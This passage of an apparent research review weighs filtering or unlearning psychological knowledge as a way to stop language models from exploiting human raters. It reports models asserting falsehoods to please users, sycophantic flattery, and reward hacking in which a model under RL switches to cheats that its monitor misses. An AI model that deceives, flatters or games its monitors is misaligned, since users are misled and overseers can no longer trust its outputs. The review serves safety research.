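A conversation can sometimes bring the knowledge back. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave unlearned models four-option questions on hazardous biology. When a model answered wrongly, they told it so and had it choose from the other three options. Models treated with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO), two methods that make unwanted text less probable, were right 51 to 68% of the time on this second attempt, compared with 33% for guessing.

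RMU held up better, at 35 to 37%. But when Pan and Wang told a Llama model treated with RMU that its answer was wrong and asked again, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, whereas the original model nearly always did. They suspect that RMU had made the model rigid instead of removing what it knew. A chatbot that won't reconsider when corrected would be a poor result for a method meant to make its answers easier to check.

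### How quickly the knowledge returns

The usual test is to train an unlearned model on the forget domain again and see how soon it catches up with the original. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering that replaced medical tokens with blanks took 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up as the unlearning method RMU did. Token filtering that let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them took 3 times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Unlearning was therefore much easier to reverse than the best filter, but not much easier to reverse than document filtering. The RMU model started out worse at medical text than the filtered models, but it improved steeply almost as soon as retraining began.

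Unlearned knowledge also returned quickly in more recent tests. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining raised the accuracy of a Llama model treated with RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity by an average of 27 percentage points. A model treated with Adaptive-RMU, a newer variant, regained 30 points. Some of the other unlearned models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. *BLADE* (2026) reports that the new unlearning method it presents also becomes less effective when the model trains on the removed material.

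It is less clear whether training on other data brings the knowledge back. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes models recovering it after harmless training on related subjects. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which even data with little connection to the unlearned subject restored it. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant ones did not.

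That last result is much more reassuring for virology than for persuasion. A developer can easily keep material about viruses out of later training, but feedback training is itself full of examples relevant to persuasion.

### Removing deception without removing knowledge

Two papers from September 2026 describe the closest work to unlearning rater exploitation. In both, the aim is to remove a behaviour without changing what the model knows about people.

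In one of them, Tang and Khanna built their forget set from the models' own lies. For example, QwQ-32B correctly answered a neutral question about where Concorde was assembled. When told to please the user, it worked out the right answer in its reasoning but then agreed with the user's wrong guess. Tang and Khanna collected pairs of answers to the same question, asked with and without pressure, and kept those where the pressure turned a truthful answer into a false one.

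Training the models to give their neutral answer even under pressure removed almost all the deception, but it also taught them to ignore their instructions. They kept 2 out of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, compared with 27 and 28 before. One model's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Ordinary tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no damage.

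Tang and Khanna's own method adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in. It also has the model practise following harmless instructions. They measured deception with an automatic check for the false claim, and had an AI judge audit what the check flagged. Deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a DeepSeek model. The models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets, respectively, and followed other instructions about as well as before. They became less willing to accept a correct suggestion when they didn't know the answer, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff because they also stopped accepting most false ones.

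After NPO, most of the flagged answers from QwQ-32B no longer asserted the false claim but still flattered users with lines like "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" A rater who likes praise might reward such an answer as readily as the original false claim.

The removal did not survive ten training steps on deceptive examples, after which the automatic check flagged 59% of QwQ-32B's answers and 79% of the DeepSeek model's. These figures overstate the return, because in an audit of relearned models only 52 to 69% of the flags were real deception. Some of it was also new learning, since the same examples made the original models give in on 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. On the other hand, 100 steps on honest answers to related questions barely changed the result. (Tang and Khanna ran that test on the simpler remedy, not on their own method.)

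The models' internal activity suggests why the removal is so shallow. After the simpler unlearning method, this activity still distinguished questions asked under pressure from neutral ones almost perfectly. Unlearning had added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few training steps could cancel. Simulating this retraining during unlearning helped the models withstand training on ten deceptive examples, but twenty-five undid the unlearning in QwQ-32B. The added protection also made the models worse at following instructions.

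### Removing the flatterer

The other paper, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), treats sycophancy as a persona, a pattern of behaviour that a model can adopt on any subject. The researchers tried to remove five personas from six models: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. For sycophancy, they had the model answer each question once as a flatterer and once as an honest and supportive adviser. The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of answer gives a direction for flattery. Their method, PACE, adjusts the weights so that a model told to flatter has less activity along that direction than when told to be honest, while the rest of its activity stays aligned with the honest case.

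The test gave each model 50 new questions and five newly worded instructions. A language model judged how strongly each answer showed the unwanted persona. The resulting forgetting score runs from 0 (the persona is fully expressed) to 100 (it is absent). Separate scores measured the desirable persona, answer quality and general ability. The table gives the forgetting scores for sycophancy in the three smaller models.

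| Model | Before | RMU | NPO | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 21 | 69 | 80 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 78 |

RMU hardly affected sycophancy, even though it was given flattering answers to unlearn. A method that works fairly well on virology may therefore do little to remove a way of speaking. PACE worked much better, and the models could still act as honest advisers, though their general ability fell by up to 3 points. In some other tests, a high forgetting score only meant that the model had broken down. For example, RMU once scored 75 on impoliteness, but the judge could assess only 3 of the model's 250 answers.

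PACE also did not remove all sycophancy. When an attacker had five attempts at rewording each request, the Llama model's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. In a printed example, a larger Gemma model that got a lighter version of the edit still praised a user's plan to take out a variable-rate mortgage on a friend's advice. Li and colleagues did not test whether the removal survives later training.

The test also differs from rater exploitation because these models flattered when instructed to, while a model in feedback training flatters because flattery is rewarded. Neither paper tests the proposal itself, since a model that has lost the habit of flattering can still explain how flattery works. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to unlearn knowledge of persuasion.

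### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Developers can prepare during pretraining to remove specific knowledge later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed *Gradient Routing*, which controls which parts of a network each piece of training text can change. If all the text on a subject changes only one part, deleting that part should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved 2 to 3% of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changed only the reserved part. They switched the reserved part off for some of the text labelled as safe, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. All other text trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

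Researchers deleted biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Afterward, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, the same as a model trained with their strictest filter, whereas a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million. The model also performed slightly worse on other subjects, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute.

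The method also works well when the labelling misses some text, a serious problem for any persuasion filter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved part had begun to handle Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too.

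Flattery is harder to separate from other text than Spanish is from English, though, because it uses the same words. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. In one experiment the subjects were topics of children's stories, which also overlap. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through its training. A model trained without any such stories did about the same, at 65%. Neither method could remove what the model learned from the other stories, and the same would presumably be true of persuasion.

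For virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the modules worked about as well as filtering. They also withstood brief retraining much better than ordinary unlearning did. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect on removed subjects grew with model size.

The main advantage is that one training run produces several models. Roland and colleagues got five combinations of abilities for a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. If persuasion were the removable ability, a developer could release the model without it and keep the full model to check the public model's answers for manipulation, or for the medical research that Skladany would exempt. With both versions from one run, something close to the missing direct test would also take little compute. But if a third or more of web text demonstrates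 persuasion, the module would have to be large, and much of the model's ordinary ability to converse might end up inside it.

Distillation can also make a removal last. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a new model from scratch to imitate an unlearned one. The new model matched one trained only on harmless data, probably because knowledge hidden in the unlearned model never appears in its answers and so can't be copied. But training a new model gives up much of unlearning's savings, and the new model would also learn any flattery that remains in the answers.

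### Before, after or during feedback training?

If a developer unlearns the knowledge first, feedback training starts from a model that rarely misleads people, but it still rewards any misleading answer that raters approve. The odds formula for feedback training suggests roughly how durable the benefit would be. In QwQ-32B, Tang and Khanna cut the odds of a deceptive answer from about 2:1 to about 1:99, or roughly 200-fold. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.53 for deceptive answers would cancel that reduction. Raters would produce that advantage by preferring the deceptive answer only 63% of the time. For the DeepSeek model, 59% would be enough.

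Those percentages are plausible, since hurried evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time. At a rate of 1 to 2.5%, a thousand answers to questions asked under pressure would also include 10 to 25 deceptive ones, enough for training to reward. But this is only an illustration, because the deception rates come from models instructed to please. If raters usually caught the lies, feedback training might leave the removal intact, as the honest training steps did.

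Unlearning after the model has been trained on feedback avoids this problem, but by then the model has already learned what raters reward. Unlearning psychology text will probably not remove a habit of inventing quotations. The developer could target the habit directly, as Tang and Khanna did, but they could only collect lies where the model gave the right answer when asked neutrally. The lies that fool raters are often about questions the developer doesn't know the answer to. Developers also keep updating their models with new rounds of feedback, so the problem with unlearning beforehand can return in the next round.

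Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) intervene during reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, they first add two sets of parameters to a model. Most answers change both sets, but when an automatic monitor flags an answer as cheating, it still earns its reward and changes only one. The researchers delete that set at the end of training. They also train the model with the other set alone, on tasks where it can't cheat.

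One toy example resembles a rater's weakness for confident answers. A small model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for saying "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor caught every word except "indeed", and penalising the flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" every time. In a larger experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles and could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognised. When that cheat was penalised, the model stopped using it and learned another, which it used on about 26% of attempts. With the new method, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

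The model did not learn the undetected tricks during that training, presumably because the detectable one still earned reward and there was no pressure to find another. Nobody has tried this with human raters. A monitor that compared quotations with the source could flag the inspector's invented testimony in the warehouse case, and questions with known answers could provide the honest practice. But a misleading answer with no false quotation would still change both sets of parameters, so deleting one set would not remove what the model had learned from that answer.

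## What would a model lose by knowing less about people?

Filtering and unlearning remove knowledge that a model could use for good as well as for harm. One example is anchoring, which Skladany would keep out of training data. A swindler with a worthless watch mentions £900 before offering it for £200, because the first number makes the second look cheap. An adviser relies on the same effect when telling a house buyer to settle on her own price before she hears the seller's. A model that had never learned about anchoring would be less useful to the swindler, but it might also fail to prepare the buyer.

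Knowledge of what reassures frightened people can also be used to help or mislead them. Patients often calm down when someone explains what will happen next. A nurse who knows this can get a patient through a scan, but a flatterer can use it to calm a patient who ought to be worried.

| Task | What the model knows about people | Good use | Bad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A smooth explanation makes learners feel they understand | Set a problem to check whether they do | Write smoothly over a gap in the argument |
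| Health advice | "10% die" frightens people more than "90% survive" | Give both figures | Give whichever figure sells the treatment |
| Counselling | People confide in someone who repeats back what they feel | Help them say what is wrong | Make them dependent on the chatbot |
| Writing | Readers trust exact figures and named witnesses | Find a real witness and cite them | Invent the inspector's testimony |
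| Spotting scams | People check less when they feel rushed | Tell the user to hang up and ring the bank | Write the scammer's script |

A rater with three minutes might well approve the bad answers in the teaching and writing rows. The other bad uses mostly depend on someone who is lonely or has money or health at stake, and a paid rater judging a stranger's question usually isn't in that position. Because all the good uses help users, removing the knowledge would take something from users in every row but protect raters in only some.

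### What people ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have measured how many requests depend on understanding people, but their usage studies give rough limits. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking for a piece of work, such as a draft or a program. The other 11% are mostly personal reflection, exploration and play. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages and writing 24%. Tutoring alone made up about a tenth, and relationships and personal reflection about 2%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still ranks practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the most common uses.

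OpenAI counts more than 5% of messages as health-related, according to eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. Many of these are probably factual questions, such as whether a drug has side effects, which a model could answer while knowing little about people. It would need to know more about them to break bad news or persuade someone to see a doctor.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they themselves should do, for instance whether to take a job. Health accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. An earlier Anthropic study used a narrower definition, counting only conversations with an emotional or psychological motive, such as counselling, coaching or companionship.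 These made up 2.9% of more than 4.5 million conversations, according to *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of that study.

Understanding people is what the user mainly needs in perhaps 2 to 6% of conversations. The share rises to more than half if we also count those where the model explains something to someone or writes for a reader, but most of those requests would suffer much less if the model knew less about people. For example, a model that knew little about employers might just write a duller cover letter.

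The risk of sycophancy is also greatest on subjects where a model most needs to understand people. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back (18% of conversations, against 9%). A filter that removed text about relationships might make a model's flattery clumsier, but it would also make its advice worse.

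Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy without removing any knowledge. It wrote practice scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had drawn sycophantic answers, and had another copy of Claude grade the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused the improvement.

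### Testing for theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. In the classic test, a character called Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves the marble to a box while she is away. The child or language model being tested then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", they have to keep what Sally believes separate from what is true.

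Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave stories of this kind to 41 open models. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, with endings such as "John thinks the book is in the…", and compared the probabilities that a model gave the two possible places:

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If a model tracks John's belief, this number should be higher when John was out of the room during the move. It was reliably higher in 14 of the 41 models. The average model was right 56.4% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and people 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's size. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a clear difference. One of the best performers was a base model, so a model can acquire much of this ability before any rater has judged its answers.

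These are small models by current standards, and the test has a known weakness. A model can answer the question about Sally correctly by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing her beliefs. Several researchers have also found that small changes to the stories cause models to make mistakes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on such tests.

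Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models act within a story instead of just observing it. Each model had a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, and could move people and objects but not talk to anyone. Some goals required giving a character a true belief, and others a false one. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, affected the human participants' results less than it affected any model's.

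Every model, like the human participants, was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about six times higher when the belief was true. To create a false belief, the model also has to control what the other person doesn't see. Slater and colleagues take this difference as a good sign for safety, and it does suggest that teaching is easier than deceiving. But the difference may not help a rater much. In the warehouse case, the model doesn't have to hide the passage that would settle the question, because the time limit already keeps the rater from finding it.

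### Persuasion without much mind-reading

If persuasive skill depended on theory of mind, a developer could hardly reduce one without reducing the other. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested the connection with a game. A persuader knows how three policy proposals would affect three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development, which makes nine facts in all. The target knows only five of them and starts out preferring the wrong proposal from the persuader's point of view. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others, which would push the target towards a different proposal. A persuader who reveals n facts at random wins with probability

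(7/9)^n · [1 − 2·(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful ones then come up. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6, so blurting things out rarely works.

The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In half the games they could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest they had to ask or guess. The target was at first a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. Moore and colleagues then used people playing an assigned role, and finally people with their own views. The table shows how often each kind of persuader succeeded.

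| Target | o3, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind shown | People, target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own views | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out what information and values the program had, it did no better than chance. But by asking few questions and revealing many facts, it persuaded real people at least as often as human persuaders did. When people's own views were at stake and hidden from it, o3 averaged 0.6 questions and 5.1 facts per game, compared with 1.3 questions and 2.6 facts for human persuaders. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues studied also persuaded people largely by making many factual claims.

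Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without human-like theory of mind. That seems right for this model and this game, but o3 could also have failed against the program because it planned poorly or because the target volunteered no information. The last row includes only 18 and 23 games for o3, after the researchers excluded more than half of all games, mainly because targets hadn't started with the expected choice. Given what they had heard, the role-players never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. So o3 persuaded them, but this isn't evidence that it exploited them.

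The results are more favourable to the proposal in games where the model was told what its target thought. Telling o3 this raised its success from 43% to 94% in the last experiment, although the difference is not statistically significant if the excluded games are counted. However, o3 got this information from the prompt, which a pretraining filter would not change. A model in feedback training also usually knows nothing about its rater, so the games where the model was not told what its target thought are the closer comparison.

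Moore and colleagues tested only one model. Nobody seems to have measured theory of mind and persuasive skill across a large set of models to see whether the two are correlated.

### What else would suffer?

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, damaged models' theory of mind directly. They found the parameters that most affected a model's answers to false-belief stories, left out those that mattered most for ordinary text, and overwrote the rest with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters lowered scores considerably, while random damage had no such effect. Llama 3 8B fell from 62% to 49% across a set of these tests, and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 67% to 43%.

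The damaged models also did worse on a general knowledge exam and at repeating a passage word for word. Wu and colleagues trace this to the mechanism most of these models use to track word order. Jamba doesn't use that mechanism, and they found no small set of parameters in it that hurt theory of mind when damaged.

This is weaker evidence for a link between social and general ability than it first appears. A theory-of-mind test about a marble moved from a basket to a box takes careful reading, as does a general task like following a clause through a contract. The damage may have impaired reading, and theory of mind only as a result. Wu and colleagues also reported the version of the damage that harmed each model most, which exaggerates the typical effect. But the experiment does point to a risk in unlearning, because a developer who trained a model to fail theory-of-mind tests could easily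 end up with one that reads badly, and might count that as a success.

A more useful experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would remove a model's understanding of people and then measure how well it tutors, comforts or negotiates.

### Which text teaches social reasoning?

A developer could limit the loss by keeping the text that teaches models to understand people, but nobody knows which text that is. The best clue comes from models that Wettig and colleagues trained on different selections of web text. One of their tests was Social IQa, which asks why people do things and how others will feel about it. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects educational pages, raised scores on an exam of general knowledge from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered Social IQa scores from 49.9% to 47.9%. The DCLM filter, which favours text resembling chatbot conversations, raised Social IQa scores slightly, to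 50.7%.

Differences this small could be chance, and the models had only 1 billion parameters. Still, training on more textbooks didn't make them better at social reasoning. *An Interdisciplinary Review of Commonsense Reasoning and Intent Detection* (2025) describes childBERT, a model that did well on simple common sense after training on children's books, though such books leave out most of what adults know about each other.

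Ordinary words carry social information. For example, Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it said where he was looking. English speakers tend to say "he thinks" when they suspect that someone is wrong. The effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so patterns in everyday language are enough to explain it, without any from textbooks.

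Nobody appears to have compared the social reasoning of models pretrained with and without psychology research, or with and without fiction. From the available evidence, a narrow filter would probably do little harm to a model's ability to understand people, but a wide filter that removed novels, quarrels and letters would probably do much more harm.

Later training might not repair that harm. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models did not acquire a general theory of mind through reinforcement learning. Learning which answers win approval is a much narrower task, and a model can do it by trial and error. A model trained on broadly filtered data could therefore learn to please raters during feedback training while remaining bad at understanding users.

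### Understanding a user and influencing one

It would help if developers could keep what a model needs to understand a user and remove what it needs to influence one. The two can be defined separately. Let s be the user's state of mind, c the conversation so far, a a possible answer and s′ the user's state of mind after reading it. Understanding then means estimating

P(s | c)

and influence requires an estimate of

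P(s′ | s, a)

A model needs only an estimate of a person's mental state, s, to notice that a user is in distress, work out what a vague question means or judge whether an email from a manager is angry. There is some evidence that estimating s and choosing what to say based on it can be separate abilities in practice. Against the program, o3 was good at choosing what to say once it knew the target's mental state, but poor at finding out what that state was.

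The distinction fails for most of the tasks in the examples above. A tutor has to predict which explanation will correct a pupil's mistake, and a nurse has to predict which words will calm a patient. A model warning someone about a scam has to predict how the caller's script will affect them. The negotiator's adviser needs to know how the seller's first price will affect the buyer. Even passing on a fact changes someone's state of mind. Slater and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shows a user the latest flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late.

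A teacher and a swindler both estimate how their words will change what someone believes. They differ in whether the resulting belief is true and whether the person would mind learning how they came to hold it. Those are differences in goals and honesty, so filtering out knowledge of how influence works can't separate the two.

The distinction would also do little to protect raters. A model in feedback training mostly exploits weaknesses that raters share, so reducing its understanding of individuals would make it less helpful to users without stopping it from exploiting those weaknesses.

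Understanding people can also make a model more honest. In one conversation that Anthropic describes, a user asked whether their text messages came across as anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A model that understood people less well could still have refused to flatter this user, but it would have struggled to give such a useful answer.

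### Exempting specialised tools

Skladany's exceptions for specialised medical and educational tools would preserve some of the benefits. A hospital could have a system that knows how frightened patients think, and a school could have one that knows how children misunderstand fractions. But people take these problems to general chatbots. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional, and an exempt tool inside a hospital wouldn't reach them.

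The exemption would mostly shift the problem of exploited raters to the specialised tool. The general model would keep whatever protection the filter gives, but the specialised tool would have the knowledge. If its developer trained it on approval, the training would encourage it to use that knowledge in a field where people like comforting answers. The developer could hire nurses or teachers as raters, since they are harder to fool about their own subject, or reward a pupil's score on a later test instead of the pupil's approval. Both are good ideas, but they would work as well for an unfiltered model.

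### A fuller model for trusted users

Anthropic already restricts access to some abilities in biology and cybersecurity through its Fable and Mythos models, and a developer could do the same for persuasion. Therapists and fraud investigators might get the less restricted version. This is a reasonable safeguard against misuse, although a developer can't tell much from a user's credentials about what they will do with a persuasive model.

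Restricting the knowledge only from release onwards would not protect raters. In an arrangement like Anthropic's, with one underlying model, the model would have the knowledge throughout feedback training. To protect raters, a developer would have to keep it out of the model until that training was over. The separable modules that Roland and colleagues built might allow this, if the developer switched the persuasion module off during feedback training and on afterwards for approved users. Nobody seems to have tested whether a module that missed feedback training would work properly with the rest of the model. A model that had already learned to seek approval might also use the new knowledge to get it.

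It is unclear how well a filtered model can recognise manipulation, so a developer might still want to keep the unfiltered model to check answers, provided that model was rewarded for something other than the same raters' approval.

### Supplying the material on request

A developer could also keep research on persuasion in a separate library and put the relevant pages in the prompt when a task needs them. A model advising a house buyer could look up anchoring, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used the abstracts in their prompts. The library would hold facts and methods but not the feel for people that models pick up from novels and conversations, so this would work only with a filter narrow enough to leave those texts in the training data.

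This compromise addresses the concern about raters better than the others do, because developers control the prompts in feedback training. They could block access to the library while raters are judging answers and allow it after release. The model would then learn what wins approval without access to the research.

This protects raters only to the extent that the research would have helped the model exploit them, and the tactics that fooled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment apparently did not require it. After release, the library would need its own controls, since a swindler could ask about anchoring as easily as a buyer could. Developers would also have to watch what else is in the prompt, because a chatbot that remembers past conversations already has notes on its user, and o3 was most persuasive when it had notes about its target's mind.
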